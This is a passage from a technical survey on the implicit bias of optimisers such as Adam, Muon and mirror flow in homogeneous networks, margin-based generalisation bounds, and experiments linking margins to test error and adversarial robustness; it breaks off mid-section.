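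To test the theory, Gronich and Vardi trained three-layer ReLU networks on 1,024 handwritten digits, with $\epsilon=0$ and very small initial weights, until the loss reached $10^{-20}$. The loss fell at the predicted rate for $\alpha\ge-0.5$ and much more slowly for $\alpha=-0.7$. The $\ell_\infty$ margin was largest for $\alpha=-0.7$ and smallest for $\alpha=-0.1$ and $\alpha=0$. They also compared five runs by the weighted margin, using the $\omega_j$ of one of them. The run that supplied the $\omega_j$ had the largest margin at a constant learning rate, as the theory predicts, but not at $\alpha=-0.7$.

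All these theorems assume that every step uses the full training set. Gronich and Vardi cite Baek and colleagues as showing that Adam can have a different bias when it takes batches in a fixed order. With weight decay, as in the variant AdamW, the weights can converge instead of growing without bound. Xie and Li showed that if they do, the limit is a KKT point for minimising the loss under a bound on the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

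### The stability constant

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2020) had reached a different conclusion in *The Implicit Regularization for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proving that Adam without momentum and the related optimiser RMSProp converge to KKT points of the ordinary $\ell_2$ problem. For AdaGrad they found a weighted $\ell_2$ margin that depends on the starting weights, as in linear models.

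The results are consistent because Wang and colleagues include a positive $\epsilon$. The gradient tends to zero during training, so $\sqrt v$ becomes much smaller than $\epsilon$. Adam then divides every gradient entry by nearly the same number, so it behaves like gradient descent. The limit therefore depends on whether $\epsilon$ is exactly zero, but $\epsilon$ has little effect on a run that ends before the gradient falls below it.

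*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* estimates how long each phase lasts for learning rates proportional to $t^{-a}$. For $a$ between $1/3$ and 1, the updates become gradient-like after on the order of $(\log\frac1\epsilon)^{1/(1-a)}$ steps, when the classifier still has a nearly maximal $\ell_\infty$ margin. If no classifier maximises both margins, getting close to the largest $\ell_2$ margin takes a number of steps that grows like a power of $1/\epsilon$. It takes this long because the weights already have length of order $\log\frac1\epsilon$ when the updates change, and turning a vector that long requires moving it a comparable distance. Gradient descent on separable data moves the weights by a distance that grows only with the logarithm of the summed learning rates.

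In the running example, suppose that both averages track the gradient exactly, that $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, and that $\beta$ starts at zero. The predictor follows the direction $(1,1)$ until its score reaches about 18, when the learning rates sum to about 6, and then turns towards $(0.2,0.4)$. The predicted label of the new input $(1,-0.7)$ changes from positive to negative at a score of 41.9, when the loss is $7\times10^{-19}$ and the learning rates sum to about three billion.

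The change also comes late in deeper networks. Gronich and Vardi repeated their digit experiment with $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ and ordinary initial weights, stopping at a loss of $10^{-10}$ or after a million steps. The margins stayed close to those with $\epsilon=0$ for most of training. Late in the runs with $\alpha\le-0.5$, the $\ell_\infty$ margin fell and the $\ell_2$ margin rose, but the schedules kept the same order by $\ell_\infty$ margin. The theory without $\epsilon$ therefore describes runs of realistic length better.

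### Muon

Muon works on a whole weight matrix at a time. If the gradient, or its running average, has singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$, the idealised step is $-\eta\,UV^\top$, which sets all nonzero singular values to 1. This is steepest descent in the spectral norm, the largest singular value of a matrix. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) shows that idealised Muon maximises the spectral-norm margin of linear classifiers.

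Gronich and Vardi prove a version for smooth homogeneous networks, up to KKT points. The norm is then the largest spectral norm of any layer. They need the same fast decay of the learning rate as for Adam. In practice Adam often trains the weights that do not form matrices. If $\eta_M$ and $\eta_A$ are the base learning rates of Muon and Adam, the combined norm is the larger of

$$\frac{\eta_A}{\eta_M}\,\max_l\lVert W_l\rVert_{\text{spectral}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lVert u\rVert_\infty ,$$

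where $u$ contains the weights that Adam trains. The ratio of the two learning rates thus becomes part of the margin. In their experiments on 2,048 digits, Muon reached the largest margin in its own norm, normalised gradient descent did so in $\ell_2$, and the sign-based methods did so in $\ell_\infty$. Sign descent with momentum outperformed Adam on the $\ell_\infty$ margin.

The standard implementation of Muon only approximates the idealised version, because computing singular values takes a lot of computation. It divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm plus $\epsilon=10^{-7}$, then applies a fixed polynomial five times. These Newton-Schulz iterations move the singular values roughly towards 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that with any fixed number of iterations and any fixed positive $\epsilon$, Muon converges to the maximum Frobenius-margin classifier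 on separable data, as gradient descent does.

This happens because a polynomial is nearly linear close to zero. Once the gradient $G$ is much smaller than $\epsilon$, the step is a constant times $G/\epsilon$ plus an error of order $\lVert G\rVert_F^2$. Wu and colleagues show that these errors have a finite sum, so the weights stay within a bounded distance of a gradient descent run, and a bounded distance does not change the limiting direction. For the standard polynomial the constant is $3.4445^5\approx485$, so the update becomes proportional to the gradient only once $\lVert G\rVert_F$ is well below $2\times10^{-10}$.

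The theorem also restricts the step size. For the logistic loss, with the standard settings and inputs of length 1, the step size can be at most $8\times10^{-10}$, far smaller than any useful learning rate. The bound for the exponential loss does not contain $\epsilon$ and is much less strict.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the possible limits with a linear classifier whose weights form a matrix $W$ and whose only training input is $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ with label $+1$. Its score is $2W_{11}+W_{22}$. The smallest Frobenius norm with score 1 belongs to $\mathrm{diag}(0.4,0.2)$ and the smallest spectral norm to $\mathrm{diag}(1/3,1/3)$, so the ratios $W_{11}/W_{22}$ are 2 and 1. They find the following limits without momentum:

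| Version of Muon | Limit of $W_{11}/W_{22}$ |
|---|---|
| Exact singular values | 1 |
| Fixed number of iterations, $\epsilon>0$ | 2 |
| Fixed number of iterations of a cubic polynomial, $\epsilon=0$ | between 1 and 2 |
| Five iterations of the standard polynomial, $\epsilon=0$ | between 0.56 and 0.75 |

In the last row the polynomial overshoots, so the smaller singular value ends up larger. Removing $\epsilon$ is therefore not enough to restore the spectral margin.

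With more iterations, the classifier can still reach the largest spectral margin. For the cubic polynomial, a fixed $\epsilon$ and learning rates proportional to $1/t$, it does so if the number of iterations per step grows like $2\log t/\log1.5$, which means 35 iterations at step 1,000 and 69 at step one million, compared with the usual five. For the standard polynomial, Wu and colleagues prove convergence to this margin only with an artificial, partly random $\epsilon$ that shrinks with the gradient. Their theorems cover linear classifiers trained on the full data set, and the limit of practical Muon in deeper networks is an open question.

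### Mirror flow

Mirror flow changes the geometry in another way. It applies the gradient to a transformed copy of the weights,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\nabla\Psi(w)=-\nabla J(w),$$

where the potential $\Psi$ is a strictly convex function. With $\Psi(w)=\frac12\lVert w\rVert^2$ this is gradient flow. The two-layer diagonal network gives another example. If its initial output is zero, gradient flow on the weights moves the predictor $\beta$ by mirror flow, with a potential called the hyperbolic entropy.

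Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove that mirror flow on a homogeneous network converges in direction to a KKT point for a norm-like function called the horizon function. This function describes the shape of the potential at very large weights. For the hyperbolic entropy it is the $\ell_1$ norm, and for $\Psi(w)=\frac1p\lVert w\rVert_p^p$ it is the $\ell_p$ norm up to a constant. Adding a quadratic term to $\Psi$ does not change its horizon function for $p>2$, but it can delay convergence. Likewise, a parameter of the hyperbolic entropy does not affect the limit but can make convergence take exponentially longer, as large initial weights do in the diagonal network.

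With $p=3$ and a single layer, the running example converges to the direction of $(0.261,0.369)$. The output on $(1,-0.7)$ is $0.003$, so the label is now barely positive. In two-layer networks, Jacobs and Montúfar find that the hyperbolic entropy leaves few active neurons, while a potential with $p=3$ leaves many. All of these runs learn new features, but they differ in how many neurons carry them.

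### The optimiser's norm and the architecture together

For another optimiser, the induced penalty uses that optimiser's norm $N$ instead of the Euclidean norm. The translation from weight space to predictor space still holds for global optima, but the resulting penalty can be quite different from the one for gradient descent.

For sign descent on a diagonal network of depth $L$, each coordinate of $\beta$ can reach $r^L$ in magnitude if no weight exceeds $r$, so the penalty depends only on $\lVert\beta\rVert_\infty$. A fully connected linear network also gives the $\ell_\infty$ norm, multiplied by a constant that depends on the hidden width. The global optimum for the training point $(1,2)$ is therefore $(1/3,1/3)$ for both architectures at every depth, whereas under gradient descent their optima differ when the depth is at least two.

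Muon behaves similarly in fully connected linear networks. The spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the spectral norms, so if the hidden layers are wide enough, the penalty for a matrix $B$ depends only on its spectral norm. In the earlier example with two yes-or-no questions, where $B_{11}$ and $B_{22}$ must be at least 1, $\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$ is the only matrix with the smallest penalty, at every depth. With gradient descent and three layers, a rank-one matrix had the smallest penalty.

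But the architecture can still matter. Consider sign descent on the two-layer convolutional network with two inputs. The smallest possible value of the largest weight is

$$\frac{\sqrt{|\hat\beta[0]|}+\sqrt{|\hat\beta[1]|}}{\sqrt2},$$

which favours a single frequency more strongly than the sum $|\hat\beta[0]|+|\hat\beta[1]|$ that applies to gradient descent. Let the training points be $(2,1)$ and $(-1,2)$, both with label $+1$. A single layer trained by either method converges to the direction of $(0.2,0.6)$. That predictor is also the global optimum for the convolutional network under gradient descent. Under sign descent the convolutional network can compute $(1,1)$ with no weight above 0.84, while $(0.2,0.6)$ needs a weight of 0.91. The global optimum is now $(1,1)$, which labels the new input $(1,-0.7)$ positive instead of negative. Only the combination of convolution and sign descent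 produces this predictor. Even then training need not reach it, because $(0.2,0.6)$ is still a local optimum.

When Adam trains a deep network with a constant learning rate, the norm contains the numbers $\omega_j$, so the induced penalty differs from run to run. Gradient descent leads a fully connected linear network to the maximum $\ell_2$-margin predictor because the Euclidean norm penalises all weights into a hidden unit equally. The norm with the $\omega_j$ generally penalises them unequally, so two runs of Adam can end with different functions, not just different weights for the same function.

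## From a margin to a bound on test error

Knowing which predictor a training method favours does not tell us how well that predictor labels new data. An argument from margin to low test error needs all of these steps:

1. Training reaches a KKT point of a margin problem.
2. That point is a global optimum.
3. The optimum minimises a known penalty on functions.
4. The target, the function that produces the true labels, has a small value of that penalty.
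5. A statistical bound turns the small penalty into a low test error.

We can combine the last two steps because the target classifies the training data correctly. When we scale it so that its smallest training score is 1, it satisfies the constraints of the margin problem, so the minimiser's penalty is at most the scaled target's.

Earlier sections showed that each of the first three steps can fail. A network with large initial weights can stay in the kernel regime for any feasible training time. The ReLU network with an idle neuron ends with about half the largest parameter-space margin, and the penalty for Adam with a constant learning rate differs from run to run.

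The statistical bound holds despite these failures, because it does not depend on how training found the predictor. After training a network, we can measure its smallest score and its norm and compute a guarantee. The first four steps are needed only to make a prediction before training. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) criticises norm-based bounds because nobody can yet calculate a trained network's norms in advance.

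### Two bounds for linear predictors

Suppose that $\beta$ scores at least 1 on each of $n$ independently drawn training examples, and that its norm is at most a number $B$ fixed in advance. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its test error is at most

$$\frac{2B\,X_2}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\qquad\text{if }\lVert\beta\rVert_2\le B,$$

$$2B\,X_\infty\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d)}n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\qquad\text{if }\lVert\beta\rVert_1\le B.$$

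Here $X_2$ is the largest Euclidean length of an input and $X_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of an input entry. Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, derive both kinds of margin bound from a single argument.

The argument replaces the error count with the ramp loss, which falls from 1 at score 0 to 0 at score 1. The average ramp loss on the training set is 0 because every training score is at least 1. The gap between the test and training averages depends on how well the allowed predictors can match random signs $\sigma_i$, a quantity called the Rademacher complexity of the class. For the $\ell_2$ norm, the best match is $B$ times the length of $\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_ix_i$, and this length is typically at most $X_2/\sqrt n$. For the $\ell_1$ norm, it is $B$ times the largest absolute value among the entries of that vector. Each absolute value is at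 most about $X_\infty/\sqrt n$, and taking the largest of $d$ multiplies this bound by $\sqrt{2\ln(2d)}$.

Each bound therefore multiplies a norm of the predictor by the dual norm of the inputs. The number of examples needed is proportional to the square of that product, with an extra factor of $\ln d$ for $\ell_1$. When the training error is zero, sharper versions of the bounds fall like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, apart from logarithmic factors.

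### Matching the norm to the target

Suppose the inputs are uniformly random vectors in $\{-1,+1\}^d$ with $d=10{,}000$, and the label is the first coordinate. The target $\beta=(1,0,\dots,0)$ has norm 1 in both $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ and classifies every input with margin 1. Every input has $\ell_\infty$ norm $X_\infty=1$ and $\ell_2$ norm $X_2=100$. The $\ell_2$ bound therefore scales as $10{,}000/n$, and the $\ell_1$ bound as $\ln(10{,}000)/n\approx9.2/n$.

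The $\ell_2$ bound is no better here than the bound from counting coordinates, which is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ for linear models. Wang gives that rate as the reason to look for norm-based bounds in high dimensions, in *Chapter 9 Norm-constrained Hypothesis Class*.

The predictors differ as much as the bounds. With 20 training examples, the maximum $\ell_1$-margin predictor is exactly the target unless some other coordinate equals the label, or its opposite, on all 20. The probability of such a coincidence is about 2%.

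With 1,000 examples, the maximum $\ell_2$-margin predictor still mislabels about 37% of new inputs. It is roughly proportional to $\sum_iy_ix_i$, whose first entry is 1,000 and whose other entries are random numbers of size about 32. On a new input, the 9,999 random entries together contribute a random amount of size about 3,200, which often outweighs the 1,000 from the first. Yet the predictor's boundary is about 3.2 from the nearest training point, while the true predictor's boundary is only 1 away, so the worse predictor has the larger Euclidean margin.

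Now suppose the target is spread over all coordinates, and each coordinate independently agrees with the label 60% of the time. The predictor with every entry equal to $0.0005$ scores about 1 on almost every input. Its $\ell_2$ norm is 0.05 and its $\ell_1$ norm is 5.

| Target | $\ell_2$ bound scales as | $\ell_1$ bound scales as |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | $10{,}000/n$ | $9.2/n$ |
| Spread over all coordinates | $25/n$ | $230/n$ |

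Ten examples are enough for the $\ell_2$ predictor in this case, since a new input's score is typically 11 standard deviations above zero. But after ten examples, about 60 coordinates agree with every label, and any weighted average of them has the maximum $\ell_1$ margin. Any one of them alone also has this margin, yet it mislabels 40% of new inputs.

On these inputs, the $\ell_1$ bound can be better than the $\ell_2$ bound by a factor of more than 1,000. The $\ell_2$ bound can be better by a factor of at most $\ln d\approx9.2$, because $\lVert\beta\rVert_1\le\sqrt d\,\lVert\beta\rVert_2$ for every predictor. If each input had a single nonzero entry, $X_2$ and $X_\infty$ would be equal and the $\ell_2$ bound would be better for every target.

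A large margin is thus informative about test error only if we specify the norm and the target and inputs suit that norm. Gradient descent is biased toward a large margin relative to the $\ell_2$ norm in a fully connected linear network of any depth, and relative to the $\ell_1$ norm in a two-layer diagonal network that leaves the kernel regime. The two networks can compute exactly the same predictors, but the fully connected one suits the target spread over many coordinates, and the diagonal one suits the target that depends on a single coordinate.

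### A network that needs fewer examples than its kernel

The same contrast between training all the weights and using fixed features appears in ReLU networks. *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the first two coordinates of an input are $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$ when the label is $+1$, and $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$ when it is $-1$, with all four cases equally likely. The other $d-2$ coordinates are random signs that carry no information about the label.

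A two-layer network with four neurons can compute the label as

$$|x_1|-|x_2| .$$

Its squared weight norm is 8, whatever the value of $d$. Since the inputs have length about $\sqrt d$, a margin bound gives a test error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, and on the order of $d$ examples are enough. Wei and colleagues prove this for the network that globally minimises the logistic loss plus a very small penalty on the squared weights. (Their theorem also mentions order $d^2$ examples for the network, which must be a slip, since its error bound and the paper's abstract both give order $d$.)

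The comparison is with the neural tangent kernel, which describes a very wide network in the kernel regime. Wei and colleagues prove that with fewer than about $d^2$ examples, every predictor that is a weighted sum of this kernel's similarities to the training points has an error rate of at least some constant. Roughly, the $d^2$ comes from counting quadratic functions. The label equals $x_1^2-x_2^2$, which isn't correlated with any single coordinate. The kernel treats all directions of the input alike, so it gives no special weight to this function, which is one of about $d^2/2$ quadratic functions. The trained network can instead turn its neurons towards the two informative coordinates.

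To prove this, Wei and colleagues had to show separately that any function built from so few examples must rely mostly on the uninformative features. Showing that the kernel has a small margin would not have been enough, because a small margin only weakens an upper bound on the error.

Because they add a small explicit penalty to the loss, they do not have to show that a KKT point is an optimum. They prove that, for homogeneous networks of any depth, the margin of the global minimiser approaches the largest parameter-space margin as the penalty coefficient shrinks to zero. This happens because the best weights are large when the coefficient is tiny, and among large weights of equal norm, those with the largest margin have the smallest loss.

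The difficulty is then to find the global minimiser. Wei and colleagues show that a noisy version of gradient descent does this in polynomial time for infinitely wide two-layer networks. The noise is equivalent to re-initialising a very small fraction of the neurons at each step. The proof excludes plain ReLU units because they are not differentiable at zero.

The result therefore does not show that unpenalised gradient descent has the same advantage. In one simulation, Wei and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 200 synthetic examples from large initial weights, with and without the penalty. Without the penalty, few neurons changed which examples they were active on, so the network stayed close to the kernel regime. The penalised network had a larger margin and higher test accuracy.

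### Structure in a few dimensions

Chizat and Bach's theorem on very wide two-layer networks holds without an explicit penalty. They compare two margins on data whose classes differ in a few directions. One is measured in the variation norm, the infinite-width form of the path norm, and the other in the kernel norm that applies when training changes only the output layer.

Project the inputs onto $r$ dimensions, choosing the projection that keeps the two classes as far apart as possible, and let $\Delta_r$ be the smallest remaining distance between inputs of opposite classes. Let $R$ be the largest length of an input. If $\Delta_r/R$ is small enough, the test error of the variation-norm predictor is at most about

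$$\frac{C(r)}{\sqrt n}\left(\frac R{\Delta_r}\right)^{(r+3)/2},$$

plus smaller terms. The exact exponent is slightly larger. For the kernel predictor, Chizat and Bach have the same bound only with $r=d$. If two directions separate the classes in a 15-dimensional problem, the exponents are 2.5 and 9.

Chizat and Bach call the bound dimension-independent because the input dimension does not appear in the first exponent, but it can still enter through $R$. If every coordinate has a similar spread, $R$ grows like $\sqrt d$, and for $r=2$ the number of examples the bound requires grows like $d^{2.5}$. This is much worse than the order $d$ of Wei and colleagues, who had a particular function with small norm, while Chizat and Bach must allow for the worst-case arrangement of the classes.

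The experiments testing this prediction used a network with 1,000 hidden ReLU units. The first two coordinates of the data fall in a $3\times3$ grid of discs, each with a random label, and the remaining coordinates are uniform noise. Over 20 runs per setting, training both layers gave a lower average test error than training only the output layer. This held as the number of examples varied in dimension $d=15$, and as the dimension varied with the number of examples fixed at 256.

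The bound agrees with the direction of this result but not with its scale. The discs are $1/8$ apart and the inputs have length at most 1.94, so $R/\Delta_2$ can be about 15.5. Even with $C(r)=1$, the bound then falls below 1 only after about 900,000 examples. For the kernel predictor, it takes about $10^{21}$. The experiment was also built with the structure that favours the variation norm, so it confirms that the penalty can match a target, but not that natural data usually have such a target.

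### Weight norms in deep networks

For a network of $q$ layers with ReLU units and no biases, let $s$ be the smallest training score. A standard bound on the test error, apart from constants and smaller terms, is

$$\frac{X_2\,\sqrt q\;\lVert W_1\rVert_F\cdots\lVert W_q\rVert_F}{s\,\sqrt n}.$$

The bound does not depend explicitly on the number of weights. If all the weights together have norm 1, the product of the layer norms is at most $q^{-q/2}$, and $s$ is the parameter-space margin $\gamma$. The bound is then at most $X_2/(\gamma\,q^{(q-1)/2}\sqrt n)$, the form that Wei and colleagues use. For fixed $\gamma$ this shrinks with depth, but they point out that $\gamma$ tends to fall with depth too. Adding width cannot reduce the largest possible $\gamma$, because a wider network can set its extra neurons to zero.

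At the optimum of a fully connected linear network, the layers have rank one and line up, so the product of their Frobenius norms equals the length of $\beta$, and the bound matches the linear one except for the factor $\sqrt q$. The product is much larger when the layers pass on many directions. A layer of 100 units that copies its input has Frobenius norm 10, so ten such layers contribute a factor of $10^{10}$ without changing the function. Bounds based on spectral norms avoid this factor, because the copying layer has spectral norm 1, but they add other terms that can grow with the width.

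A related problem is that a wide network can have such a large path norm that the bound is vacuous, meaning that it excludes no possible error rate. For example, suppose a two-layer network has 262,144 hidden units, incoming weights of length $\sqrt2$ and random output weights with variance $2/262{,}144$, a common scale for initial weights. Its path norm is about 820 before training starts. With 13,007 examples of length 1, dividing by $\sqrt n$ gives 7.2, although no error rate can exceed 1.

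In 2019, Nagarajan and Kolter reported that the weight norms of trained networks grew with the number of training examples, so quickly that several bounds increased as data were added, even though the test error fell. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (Katende, 2026) still lists this behaviour among the main limitations of uniform convergence. Uniform convergence means that training and test error are close for every predictor in a class at once, and margin bounds rely on it for the ramp loss.

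Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that in a simple linear problem, any two-sided bound of this type is vacuous, even if the class contains only the predictors that gradient descent finds on typical data sets. These predictors have a small test error, so the bounds are vacuous because of the method of proof.

### When a large margin is not large enough

*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (Glasgow, Wei and colleagues, 2022) explains how this happens and proves a different kind of margin bound for the same linear problem. Each input is $y\mu+\xi$, where $\mu$ is a fixed vector of length 1 and $\xi$ is random noise of length about $\sigma\sqrt d$, perpendicular to $\mu$. With $n=1{,}000$, $d=40{,}000$ and $\sigma^2=0.05$, the noise is about 45 times as long as the signal.

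The predictor $\mu$ is always right and has margin 1. A second predictor of length 1 ignores $\mu$ and memorises the noise in the training examples. With so many dimensions, it has a margin of about 1.4, but it is no better than chance on new data. The maximum-margin predictor combines the two, with weights of about 0.58 on $\mu$ and 0.81 on the second predictor, and has a margin of about 1.7.

On a new input, the signal contributes 0.58 to the mixture's output. The memorised part contributes a random amount of size about 0.18, because new noise is almost perpendicular to the old. The mixture therefore mislabels fewer than 0.1% of new inputs. The purely memorising predictor has 81% of the maximum margin but an error rate of 50%.

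Reversing the sign of the first weight gives a predictor with weights $-0.58$ and $0.81$. It still labels every training example correctly, with about a third of the maximum margin, but it mislabels more than 99.9% of new inputs. It is also nearly the maximum-margin predictor for a data set with the same noise and the signal reversed.

A bound that holds for every signal direction must therefore allow for this predictor. If the bound has the form $G/\gamma^p$, it must be close to 1 at a third of the maximum margin. At the maximum margin it is then at least about $1/3$ for $p=1$ and $1/10$ for $p=2$, although the true error is below $0.1\%$.

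Glasgow and colleagues avoid this problem by bounding the test error only for predictors whose margin is within a small fraction of the maximum. If $d/n$ is large enough, the bound is $e^{-n/(36d\sigma^4)}+e^{-n/8}$. The first term tends to zero as the noise shrinks, but the constant 36 makes the bound 0.76 in the numerical example.

They prove a similar result for two-layer networks on a noisy version of Wei and colleagues' problem, with fixed output weights and units that compute $\max(0,z)^h$ for $1<h<2$. Let $\kappa=n/(d\sigma^2)$. If $d/n$ is large and the noise is small, all networks with nearly the maximum margin have low test error when $\kappa$ exceeds $2\cdot4^{1/h}-4$, while uniform bounds fail when $\kappa$ is below 4. For $h=1.5$, these networks therefore generalise when $\kappa$ is between 1.04 and 4, but uniform bounds cannot show it. For plain ReLU units, where $h=1$, both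 thresholds equal 4.

This makes it more important whether training reaches an optimum or only a KKT point. A classical bound weakens gradually as the margin falls below the maximum. But in the problems of Glasgow and colleagues, a network with half the maximum margin can do no better than guessing on test data, and the theorems about gradient flow on general homogeneous networks don't guarantee any particular fraction of the maximum margin.

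Uniform bounds can be accurate in high dimensions. *Optimistic Rates* (2021) describes earlier work in which a bound restricted to low-norm predictors with zero training error closely tracks the test error of Gaussian linear regression.

### Bounds in 2025 and 2026

For networks with one hidden layer, norm-based bounds have become numerically meaningful. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, replace the length $\lVert w_j\rVert$ of each neuron's incoming weights in the path norm with the distance those weights move during training. This removes most of what random starting weights contribute to the ordinary path norm.

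They trained networks to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. The widest network had more than 260 million weights and was trained on 13,007 digits. With all constants included, their bound stayed below 1 in every setting, and none of the earlier bounds they tested did.

However, Lei and Xie stopped training once the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes over the digits or 50 over CIFAR-10. If training continues on separable data, the weights grow until their starting values are negligible, so the distance moved approaches the full length of the weights and the new bound loses its advantage. The bound is therefore most useful early in training, before the late phase that the margin theorems describe.

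Constants in a bound can also hide a proven advantage. Lei and Xie give an explicit version of the ordinary path-norm bound, with leading term $4(P+1)X_2/\sqrt n$ for path norm $P$. The function $|x_1|-|x_2|$ has $P=4$, so in Wei and colleagues' problem with $d=100$, this term falls below 1 only after about 40,000 examples, or $4d^2$.

Recent assessments of bounds for deeper networks are mostly negative. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes norm-based bounds as generally vacuous and sometimes negatively correlated with how well networks generalise. It adds that some bounds cannot be computed because they contain unknown constants. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) criticises earlier bounds for scaling badly with depth and for ignoring low rank in the weight matrices. Ignoring low rank matters here because gradient descent is known to favour low-rank weight matrices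 in several architectures.

*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) is more favourable, and reports that norm-based PAC-Bayesian bounds give non-vacuous estimates for practical networks. PAC-Bayesian bounds concern the average error of randomly perturbed weights, and depend on how far the distribution of these weights is from one chosen before training. In Lei and Xie's comparison, however, an earlier norm-based PAC-Bayesian bound exceeded 1 in at least one setting, even with a single hidden layer.

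*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a bound for fully connected deep networks that depends on the particular trained network and its data. The paper describes this bound as exponentially tighter than those based on products of norms. Those products can be very large, such as the factor of $10^{10}$ from ten copying layers, so the new bound could still be above 1.

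## Experiments and counterexamples on margins, test error and robustness

Every margin bound improves as the normalised margin grows, so a network trained long after it has fit its data should become more accurate, or at least more robust. Lyu and Li tested both expectations on images.

### Training far beyond a perfect fit

Lyu and Li trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on the MNIST digits, using stochastic gradient descent in batches of 100. They kept biases only in the first layer, so the network was homogeneous. Because the margin grows slowly at a constant learning rate, they set the learning rate to a factor divided by the current training loss, and tuned that factor after every epoch (pass over the data). The loss then fell exponentially and became so small that they needed special numerical code to represent it.

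The table follows one such run. The normalised margin here is the smallest score divided by the product of the layers' Euclidean norms.

| Epoch | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | $10^{-10}$ | $5.65\times10^{-5}$ | 99.3% |
| 75 | $10^{-15}$ | $9.50\times10^{-5}$ | 99.3% |
| 107 | $10^{-20}$ | $1.30\times10^{-4}$ | 99.3% |
| 935 | $10^{-120}$ | $4.61\times10^{-4}$ | 99.2% |
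| 10,000 | $10^{-882}$ | $1.18\times10^{-3}$ | 99.1% |

The margin grew 21-fold, so the leading term of a bound inversely proportional to it fell 21-fold. Errors on the 10,000 test images nevertheless rose from about 70 to about 90. This is consistent with the bound, which is only an upper limit, but it shows that among networks with perfect training accuracy, a larger margin need not mean a lower test error. On CIFAR-10, with a variant of the VGG-16 image classifier, the margin also kept growing while the test accuracy changed only slightly. Lyu and Li cite Wei and Ma, who proposed a different quantity, the all-layer margin, and found in experiments that enlarging it improves accuracy.

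Robustness improved more clearly. Lyu and Li measured it with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that makes the network mislabel an image. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a change of length 0.3 could alter nine pixels by 0.1 each. On training images, for changes shorter than about 0.3, each network with a larger margin was more robust. For longer changes, the final network was always much more robust than the one from epoch 38, but in some ranges it was no more robust than those from epochs 75 to 935. On test images, the five networks were almost equally robust to changes shorter than 0.2, and the gains appeared only for longer changes.

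If changing the input by a distance $r$ changes the normalised score by at most $\beta r$, the decision boundary is at least (normalised margin)$/\beta$ away from a training point. A larger margin therefore guarantees a larger distance only if $\beta$ does not grow too. Lyu and Li found that robustness grew much less than the margin, so they suspect that the value of $\beta$ near the data changed during training.

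### Accurate networks that are easy to fool

Longer training made these networks more robust, but their limit may still be far less robust than other networks that fit the same data. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, prove that this happens on clustered data. Their inputs form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions, and all points in a cluster share a label. The cluster centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular, so they lie about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart. The network has two layers and any number of ReLU neurons with biases.

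With at least $k(\ln d)^2$ training examples, every cluster is likely to appear in the training set, and every KKT point of the parameter-space margin problem has low test error with high probability. The proof works directly with the KKT equations, which imply that each neuron is a combination of training inputs and that the positive neurons respond to all the positive clusters. It does not require the KKT point to be a global optimum or use a bound that holds for all networks with small weights.

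The assumptions make this an easy problem. The labels contain no noise, and adding up the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label, gives a linear predictor that classifies almost every input correctly. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds with many more clusters, when no linear predictor can separate them.

If each label has a fixed share of the clusters, moving an input a distance of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ along the same sum of centres is enough to flip the networks' prediction. A single vector, up to sign, works for almost all test inputs and every KKT point. But Frei and colleagues construct a network with one neuron per cluster that is just as accurate and, on almost all inputs, keeps its prediction under any change shorter than $\sqrt d/8$.

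A numerical case shows why training prefers the fragile network. Let $d=10{,}000$ and $k=100$, with exactly perpendicular centres $\mu_j$, half of them positive, and ignore the noise within clusters. The centres have length 100. Up to tiny corrections from the biases, one KKT point has just two neurons:

$$f(x)=\max\Big(0,\ \tfrac1d\sum_{\text{positive}}\mu_j\cdot x\Big)-\max\Big(0,\ \tfrac1d\sum_{\text{negative}}\mu_j\cdot x\Big).$$

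Every centre has a score of 1. If we start at a positive centre, subtract 1% of every positive centre and add 1% of every negative one, the first term falls from 1 to 0.5 and the second rises from 0 to 0.5, so the output is 0. This change has length 10, although the nearest centre with the opposite label is 141 away.

The robust network gives neuron $j$ the incoming weights $4\mu_j/d$, a bias of $-2$ and an output weight of $\pm1$. The bias keeps the neuron inactive except near its own cluster, and no change to the input with norm below 50 can flip the label of a cluster centre. But this bias is large compared with the other incoming weights, which have a norm of only 0.04. Scaled to a score of 1, the robust network has a squared weight norm of at least 200, compared with 0.28 for the fragile one. A preference for small weights therefore favours the fragile network, even though the nearest-neighbour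 classifier is robust on data with tight clusters.

The conclusion depends on the activation function. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, cite a 2025 proof by Min and Vidal that gradient flow does find robust classifiers on clustered data if the activation is a polynomial version of the ReLU.

### Slow progress towards a robust boundary

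Smorodinsky and colleagues themselves ask how long gradient descent takes when its limit is robust. Their network has one input and two neurons,

$$f(x)=\max(0,\,w_1x+b_1)-\max(0,\,w_2x+b_2),$$
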